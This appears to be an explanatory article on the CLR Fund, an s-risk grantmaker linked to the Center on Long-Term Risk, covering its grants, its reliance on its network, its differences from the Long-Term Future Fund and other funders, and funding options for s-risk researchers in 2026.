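The managers sometimes backed people despite doubts about their projects. In the 2019 round, Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller asked for $75,000 to study how competitors might defuse a race to build powerful AI. They wanted to extend a well-known mathematical model of such races by simulating many individual actors.

Many of the managers' advisers liked the general direction and thought the team competent. But one who reviewed the project in more detail came to a tentative negative conclusion and thought the team might need more research experience. Another doubted that such simulations could yet produce useful findings about AI races, and urged the team to make sure the work would connect to real problems. The managers also noticed that the team kept asking for outside input but seemed to make less productive use of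 criticism than other grantees did.

The fund gave the team $20,000, a little over a quarter of what they had asked for, and encouraged them to consider other lines of research. The managers said they were investing more in the team's careers and learning than in the proposal. They were particularly impressed by Müller, who had earned money to give it away and was unusually alert to the risk of accidental harm. Some of the managers also thought their own pessimism might be wrong, and that the team could learn something even by ignoring their advice.

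This was a cheap way to act on a disagreement, but the fund could not learn much from $20,000 split four ways, and it's hard to see what result would have counted against the decision. The fund also had far more money than it could spend at the time.

### How small was the circle?

One objection to grants like those to Pulver, Treutlein and Oesterheld is that donors gave money to prevent s-risks, and a few people who knew each other spent much of it on former colleagues. When the managers explained the grants to Pulver and Treutlein, they gave the same two answers in identical words. They said that grants in their existing network were "particularly cost-effective for us to make", and that they were also investing time and resources in getting to know many other potential grantees.

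The first answer is partly convincing, because time was scarcer than money at the fund and it takes less time to assess someone you have already worked with. But saving time does not improve the decision. Former colleagues may overrate each other, and a manager who rarely assesses strangers has few other people to compare them with.

The grant list and CLR's team page show how much the fund relied on its network. Apart from the team of four, 34 named people have received grants. By the time of their first grant, 12 of them had worked for CLR or been accepted to its summer research fellowship, which lasts about three months. These 12 received about $540,000, a third of all the money. Another four joined CLR's staff or the fellowship later. The true figures may be higher, because the team page doesn't list all former staff and three recipients are anonymous.

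The managers' second answer fits some years much better than others. In 2020, all five new grants went to people they already knew to some extent. Two recipients were former staff, DiGiovanni was one of CLR's summer fellows, Svarc had been through two application processes with them, and they knew the leadership of the fifth recipient, the charity Animal Ethics. In 2022, none of the eight new grants went to anyone CLR lists as a past employee or fellow, though Chan had received a grant before. Two of the three grants since the start of 2025 went to that year's summer fellows.

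Strangers could enter this small circle, mostly through the fellowship, but they usually had to pass CLR's own selection first. In 2020, the fellowship's first year, 67 people applied and CLR made 11 offers. CLR credited the programme with at least four hires and two grants. Cooper was one of those first fellows, and about a year later she was helping to decide the fund's grants.

Two grants came close to breaking the rule against funding CLR's own projects. In 2024 the fund paid Niels Warncke £3,200 and Dylan Xu $3,000 to work on projects with CLR's staff before the two men joined as fellows. The sums were small and neither man was on the staff at the time, but CLR was in effect helping to pay for its own collaborations.

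### Where the grantees went

Three grantees later held senior research posts at CLR. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the research staff in 2020, two years after his grant, and became a lead researcher. He left in early 2022 but still advises CLR. DiGiovanni was on the staff by 2022, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, and now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements. He was studying for a doctorate when the fund supported him, but he has a master's degree from Michigan instead. Warncke became a fellow in 2024 and was leading CLR's empirical research by the end of 2025, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

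It is hard to know how much the grants contributed to this. DiGiovanni and Warncke already had places on the fellowship, so CLR might have hired them anyway. Kokotajlo received his grant well before his job, but the Effective Altruism Foundation announced at the time that he was already planning to work on his dissertation with Oesterheld and Treutlein.

Oesterheld did move to Carnegie Mellon, where he is assistant director of a lab on the foundations of cooperative AI. He also mentors CLR's summer fellows. CLR's grant list does not cover the later careers of Pulver, Svarc or Harris.

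### Wild animals, digital minds and moral concern

At its launch, the fund gave second-tier priority to "moral circle expansion", which means getting people to give moral consideration to all sentient beings. Even so, three of the 13 grants under the first managers supported work on wild animals or people's moral views. These three grants totaled $112,609, a fifth of what the fund had paid out by the end of 2020.

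The first grant on the list, from September 2018, was $26,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities for two surveys. The main one covered the views of people in effective altruism on population ethics, which includes how to weigh happy future lives against miserable ones. The managers hoped people who knew each other's values would find it easier to cooperate, perhaps through "moral trades", in which each side does something the other cares about more. Some people might also change their priorities after an open discussion. The managers thought nobody else was likely to fund this survey.

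The second survey asked a representative sample about reducing the suffering of wild animals. Academics at Cornell University worked on it with David Moss, who led both surveys. The managers thought it less valuable than the first. CLR's grant list gives no results for either survey.

A year later the fund gave $39,200 to Wild Animal Initiative for research on wild-animal welfare from a longtermist perspective. The managers did not think such research served the fund's main priorities, though they thought it might increase people's concern for preventing suffering. They also found the longtermist part of the proposal underdeveloped and some of the expected benefits too optimistic. They were interested in whether people could make lasting improvements to wild animals' lives, and whether they could reverse an intervention that went wrong. They approved the grant partly because the fund had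 so much money. They disclosed that one of the two projects that merged to form the charity had come from the Effective Altruism Foundation. In 2020 the charity published a post on designing interventions for the long term.

The managers had warned that they might make no more grants in this area, but in August 2020 they gave Animal Ethics a larger one, of $47,409. The charity planned to use publications and outreach to interest academics and animal advocates in wild-animal suffering. The managers said they had not investigated the charity very thoroughly, given the size of the grant, although it is the thirteenth largest on the list. They trusted the charity's leaders and liked their ideas for building an academic field.

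Their argument concerned moral attitudes more than animals. They tentatively believed that careful work on wild-animal suffering could change people's moral outlook for a long time, because people would learn to recognise a problem even when it is inconvenient and hard to solve. They also noticed that several people who were very active on s-risks had built an identity as activists around wild-animal suffering.

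The same work could do harm. Someone who concludes that most wild animals live miserable lives might decide that fewer wild places would be better, and the managers worried about activists calling for the wholesale destruction of rainforests. They thought Animal Ethics understood this danger and presented the subject responsibly. But they were unsure how much the field should grow, and promised to examine whether such work was "robustly valuable" before considering another grant to the charity. Neither Animal Ethics nor Wild Animal Initiative appears on the list again.

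Other donors could support these groups on a much larger scale. In spring 2022 the Animal Welfare Fund gave Wild Animal Initiative $400,000, about ten times the earlier grant, and Rethink Priorities $250,000 for a year's research on wild animals and invertebrates, according to EA Funds' *March - April 2022: Animal Welfare Fund Grants*. Since then the CLR Fund has supported individuals in this area instead. In November 2022 it gave Gary O'Brien £8,000 to free him from teaching in the last year of his PhD so he could study wild-animal suffering over the long term. The same day, it gave Asher Soryl $7,000 for work on the ethics of panspermia, the spreading of life to other planets, which could also spread suffering.

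In December 2024 Ali Ladak received £18,000 for the final year of a PhD on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds, or how people judge what they owe to each. His is the only grant on the list whose description mentions digital minds. CLR has not published its reasons, but the subject is related to the fund's main concern, suffering on an astronomical scale. In the discussion of the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020, a member of the foundation said yes when asked whether such suffering would mostly involve artificial sentience. The plans also listed whether and how to advocate rights for sentient digital minds as a very important topic outside the foundation's research agenda.

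## How its priorities differed from those of other longtermist funders

At the launch, the Effective Altruism Foundation advised donors to choose its fund over the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) if they wanted to improve the quality of the long-term future, above all by addressing s-risks from AI, and trusted the fund's managers or the foundation. Donors might have this priority because they give special moral weight to suffering. People who care as much about happiness as about suffering could share it if they expect the future to go badly or think that too few people work on s-risks.

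In the discussion under the announcement, someone answering for the fund said that the LTFF was partly motivated by "astronomical waste", the idea that if humanity dies out early, an enormous number of good lives will never be lived. This idea is less persuasive to people who prioritize reducing suffering.

The managers did not want their own disagreement about extinction, between Vollmer and either Gloor or Tomasik, to affect grants, and they would avoid anything that other plausible moral views strongly opposed. A later comment from the fund's side gave the example of a nearly utopian future in which a small part of the population suffers because of some problem. Almost every moral view would favour solving that problem in a targeted way, but only a few would favour preventing the whole future, including its happiness, to avoid it. The commenter was willing to make extinction somewhat more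 likely in exchange for fewer s-risks, but only to avoid futures that are uncontroversially terrible or that contain most of what suffering-focused people want to prevent. The commenter doubted that a future with ten billion happy people for every unhappy one met either condition.

This rule is hard to follow because, as the commenter admitted, we have only crude ways to influence the far future. It still left the fund a lot of common ground with other longtermists. The foundation agreed with a reader that the fund's priority areas would apply to much of AI risk. It said it might even support established organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, though the fund never did.

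### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was far larger than the CLR Fund. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 LTFF grants in the 16 months from January 2022. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next 11 months. The table compares both periods with the CLR Fund's list of grants, with pounds converted at the exchange rates of the time.

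| Period | LTFF | CLR Fund |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million in 327 grants | About $280,000 in nine new grants and two renewals |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million in 141 grants | About $102,000 in five grants |

Over the 16 months of the first period, the LTFF paid out about 43 times as much as the CLR Fund. Their average grants were much closer in size, at about $37,000 for the LTFF and about $25,000 for the CLR Fund's new grants. Both funds gave mostly to individuals.

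The LTFF could also make much larger grants to one person. In April 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, who studies how AI systems come to have the goals they do. That is almost as much as the CLR Fund's nine new grants combined. Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who assessed the grant, disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. He backed Turner anyway because the results had been better than he expected, and he thought it especially important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong. The CLR Fund's managers had also backed a team whose project they doubted, but with a much smaller grant of $20,000.

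The LTFF spent most of its money on AI safety, but it also funded work on pandemics and nuclear war, a platform for betting play money on forecasts, meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a novel based on the effective altruism community. None of the public grant summaries for the first period mentions s-risks.

The two funds still supported some of the same subjects. In June 2022 the CLR Fund paid Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 to summarise infra-Bayesianism, a theory by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy about how agents should learn and act when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world. Ten months later the LTFF approved $100,000 for Kosoy's wider research, which covered half her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the rest. Habryka relied mostly on references for this grant and had found nobody who could explain the work to him in a relatively straightforward way.

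No publicly named grantee received money from both funds during those 16 months, but two people did at different times. Daniel Kokotajlo, an early CLR Fund grantee, got $10,000 from the LTFF in 2023 for a retreat on cooperation between agents in a very large universe. The CLR Fund had supported him to study this kind of subject, but the LTFF gave a more general reason for its grant, which was that such retreats are cheap and productive and only people with a real interest in the topic attend. Julia Karbing received $60,000 from the LTFF in 2022 for paid AI safety internships at Oxford, and £10,355 from the CLR Fund in 2024 towards her doctorate.

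Some grants could have come from either fund. The CLR Fund gave Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea £43,000 for a year's research on short AI timelines, the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon. It gave Nandi Schoots £9,060 to study why neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. These two grants made up more than a quarter of its new money in the period. The LTFF supported two small projects on whether AI systems could be conscious, at about $11,000 each. It justified one of them with a concern that sounds like an s-risk, that people might create many copies of AI systems and treat them immorally, partly out of ignorance about what the systems want.

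So the philosophical difference between the funds is a poor guide to any single grant. They differed more in whether a shortage of money limited their grants. By July 2023 the LTFF had less than $1 million left, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly 40% of the grants it thought good enough to make. The CLR Fund ended 2023 with more money than it had paid out that year. A donor who thought both funds chose grants equally well would have had good reason to give to the LTFF, where an extra $25,000 would probably have gone to someone already waiting for it.

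### Open Philanthropy and the communication guidelines

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1 million to EAF. Spread over two years, the grant would cover about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020. Open Philanthropy said it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but it thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", though it liked some projects without reservation.

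A major purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF was to encourage it and other grantees in the field to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. This aim was close to the fund managers' own rule about other moral views. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community.

It is unclear whether any of this money was meant for grants. Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would support some of EAF's research and general operations, while the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it would also support grantmaking. Both descriptions may be accurate, since "grantmaking" could refer to the staff time needed to run a fund. The CLR Fund had little need for more money to grant, because it already had $600,000 that it could not spend.

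Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, also worked with EAF on how to write about the long-term future. This led to two sets of guidelines, one for each side. Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked longtermist organisations to pay more attention to the concerns of people who focus on suffering. Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours endorsed his guidelines, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

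The other set was *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). Its four authors included Vollmer and Gloor, two of the fund's three managers at the time, and Torges, who became a manager later. They asked writers worried about future suffering to be more nuanced about pessimistic views, to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to anticipate misunderstandings. EAF also wanted people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing to share its commitment against violence. This is a sensible precaution, because the group's ideas could lead someone to think human extinction would be an improvement.

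The arrangement resembles the moral trades that the fund had hoped to encourage with its first grant. Each side would change its writing in ways that mattered to the other. But a reader of EAF's plans for 2020 thought the trade was lopsided. People who care equally about happiness and suffering already have reason to worry about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them. The suffering-focused side had to give up more, because its guidelines asked authors to include some of the best arguments against their own moral views and, where appropriate, to mention how widely others accept those arguments.

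The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) replied that both sets of guidelines asked for much the same thing, and that authors should still present their own views honestly. It also thought balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism. The reader accepted that the exchange might be fair after all, but asked whether the guidelines would discourage people from arguing against work on extinction risks. EAF replied briefly that such arguments seemed fine. It was more worried that advocacy for voluntary human extinction might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing.

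The philosopher Simon Knutsson was more hostile. In a critique of effective altruism and the study of existential risk, Knutsson (2019) described a pattern in which people who wanted influence acted in ways that seemed misleading, manipulative or opaque. He thought this was corrupting research. In a separate exchange, Knutsson (2019) questioned Torges about EAF's guidelines and asked if he could publish the answers. EAF had told readers of the September 2019 version to check with Torges before sharing it.

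CLR accepted part of the complaint about secrecy. It admitted that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines as systematically as it should have, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full text sooner. EAF published the guidelines in December 2019.

The best reason to take the critics seriously is that EAF expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. EAF said it had already come to consider research more pressing than public moral advocacy, so the money need not have changed its views. But it is hard to tell cooperation from deference when a small field hopes for money from a large funder with different values. CLR postponed its promised reassessment of the guidelines from the end of 2020 to 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, it extended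 its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

### Funders with similar aims and more money

By the end of 2020 CLR had found a funder whose outlook was much closer to its own. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, later renamed Polaris Ventures, was a new nonprofit that aimed to improve the quality of life of future generations. CLR's staff advised it and planned to recommend grants for it to make, while the CLR Fund would remain independent. In 2021 the Center gave CLR about $1.24 million, more than twice what the CLR Fund paid out that year, which was the fund's busiest. Staff were pleased with the size and rigour of their recommendations, but they had mostly investigated opportunities they heard about through people they knew.

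The Center for Emerging Risk Research also provided the initial endowment of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. By December 2024 the foundation had listed 12 grants worth about $3.1 million, roughly twice what the CLR Fund has ever granted. The average grant, about $260,000, is slightly more than the CLR Fund's largest grant.

One of the first grants was $500,000 for a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The lab studies decision theory and game theory that could help advanced AI systems avoid catastrophic failures to cooperate. In 2020, CLR was also exploring whether to found a university institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI. It has not said whether the two plans were connected, but the CLR Fund supported Caspar Oesterheld before he moved to the lab.

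The CLR Fund paid for two years of Michael Wellman's work on bargaining, starting in late 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation then gave $347,424 for a 2024–2026 project in which he and Mithun Chakraborty are developing ways to measure how cooperative AI agents are. This looks like a good outcome for a small fund that took a risk on an academic before a richer funder supported him, though Wellman was already an established professor and the foundation might have found him anyway.

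These bodies probably funded large university projects on cooperation that the CLR Fund would otherwise have paid for. The CLR Fund made its last grant to any institution, for Wellman's first project, in the same year that the Cooperative AI Foundation started funding university labs. CLR's staff also had less reason to build up their own fund once they could recommend grants to a bigger one. However, CLR has not given this as the reason. Another reason was that it needed to do more research on bargaining first.

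Funders with broader aims have also paid for work on s-risks by supporting CLR directly. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* lists $1,327,000 for CLR from a single funding round, more than four fifths of everything the CLR Fund has granted since 2018. The CLR Fund cannot give money to CLR, so these grants did not replace its own. But they suggest that larger funders found it easier to support an organisation they knew than to look for individual s-risk researchers.

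### Where an applicant can turn in 2026

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it in 2026, after it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but many now do. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy had created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund, and some put the charity's reputation at risk.

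About a quarter of the remaining money, some $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with a full-time team. It takes applications all year and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. Its main aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and it supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI.

The new fund, run by EA Funds, also covers digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. EA Funds expects this and other subjects beyond catastrophic risk to make up a small minority of grants. Its *Transformative AI Fund* attributes this to the small number of applications it expects. Neither description mentions s-risks.

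The LTFF's managers set aside the other three quarters, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka started where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. Individuals can apply. The first round was expected to pay out between $15 million and $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. One reader pointed out that in such a small field, much of the money would go to friends and former colleagues of the people giving it. The CLR Fund has the same problem on a smaller scale.

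The best funder for someone working on s-risks depends on how well the work fits another field. University researchers who study bargaining or cooperation can try the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was encouraging applications at the end of 2024. Projects on digital minds or AI safety in general fit the Transformative AI Fund, and Lightcone Commons is open to many kinds of work on advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk is the obvious place to ask about funding for work on acausal interactions or on s-risks as such.

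All three grants the CLR Fund has made since the start of 2025 were for $5,000 or less, below the usual minimum at the Transformative AI Fund. A grant of that size might pay for a few weeks of work on an unusual idea. Someone who needs a year's salary would have to persuade CLR's managers to give far more than they recently have, or convince a general AI safety funder that the project is worthwhile even for people who don't prioritize reducing suffering.
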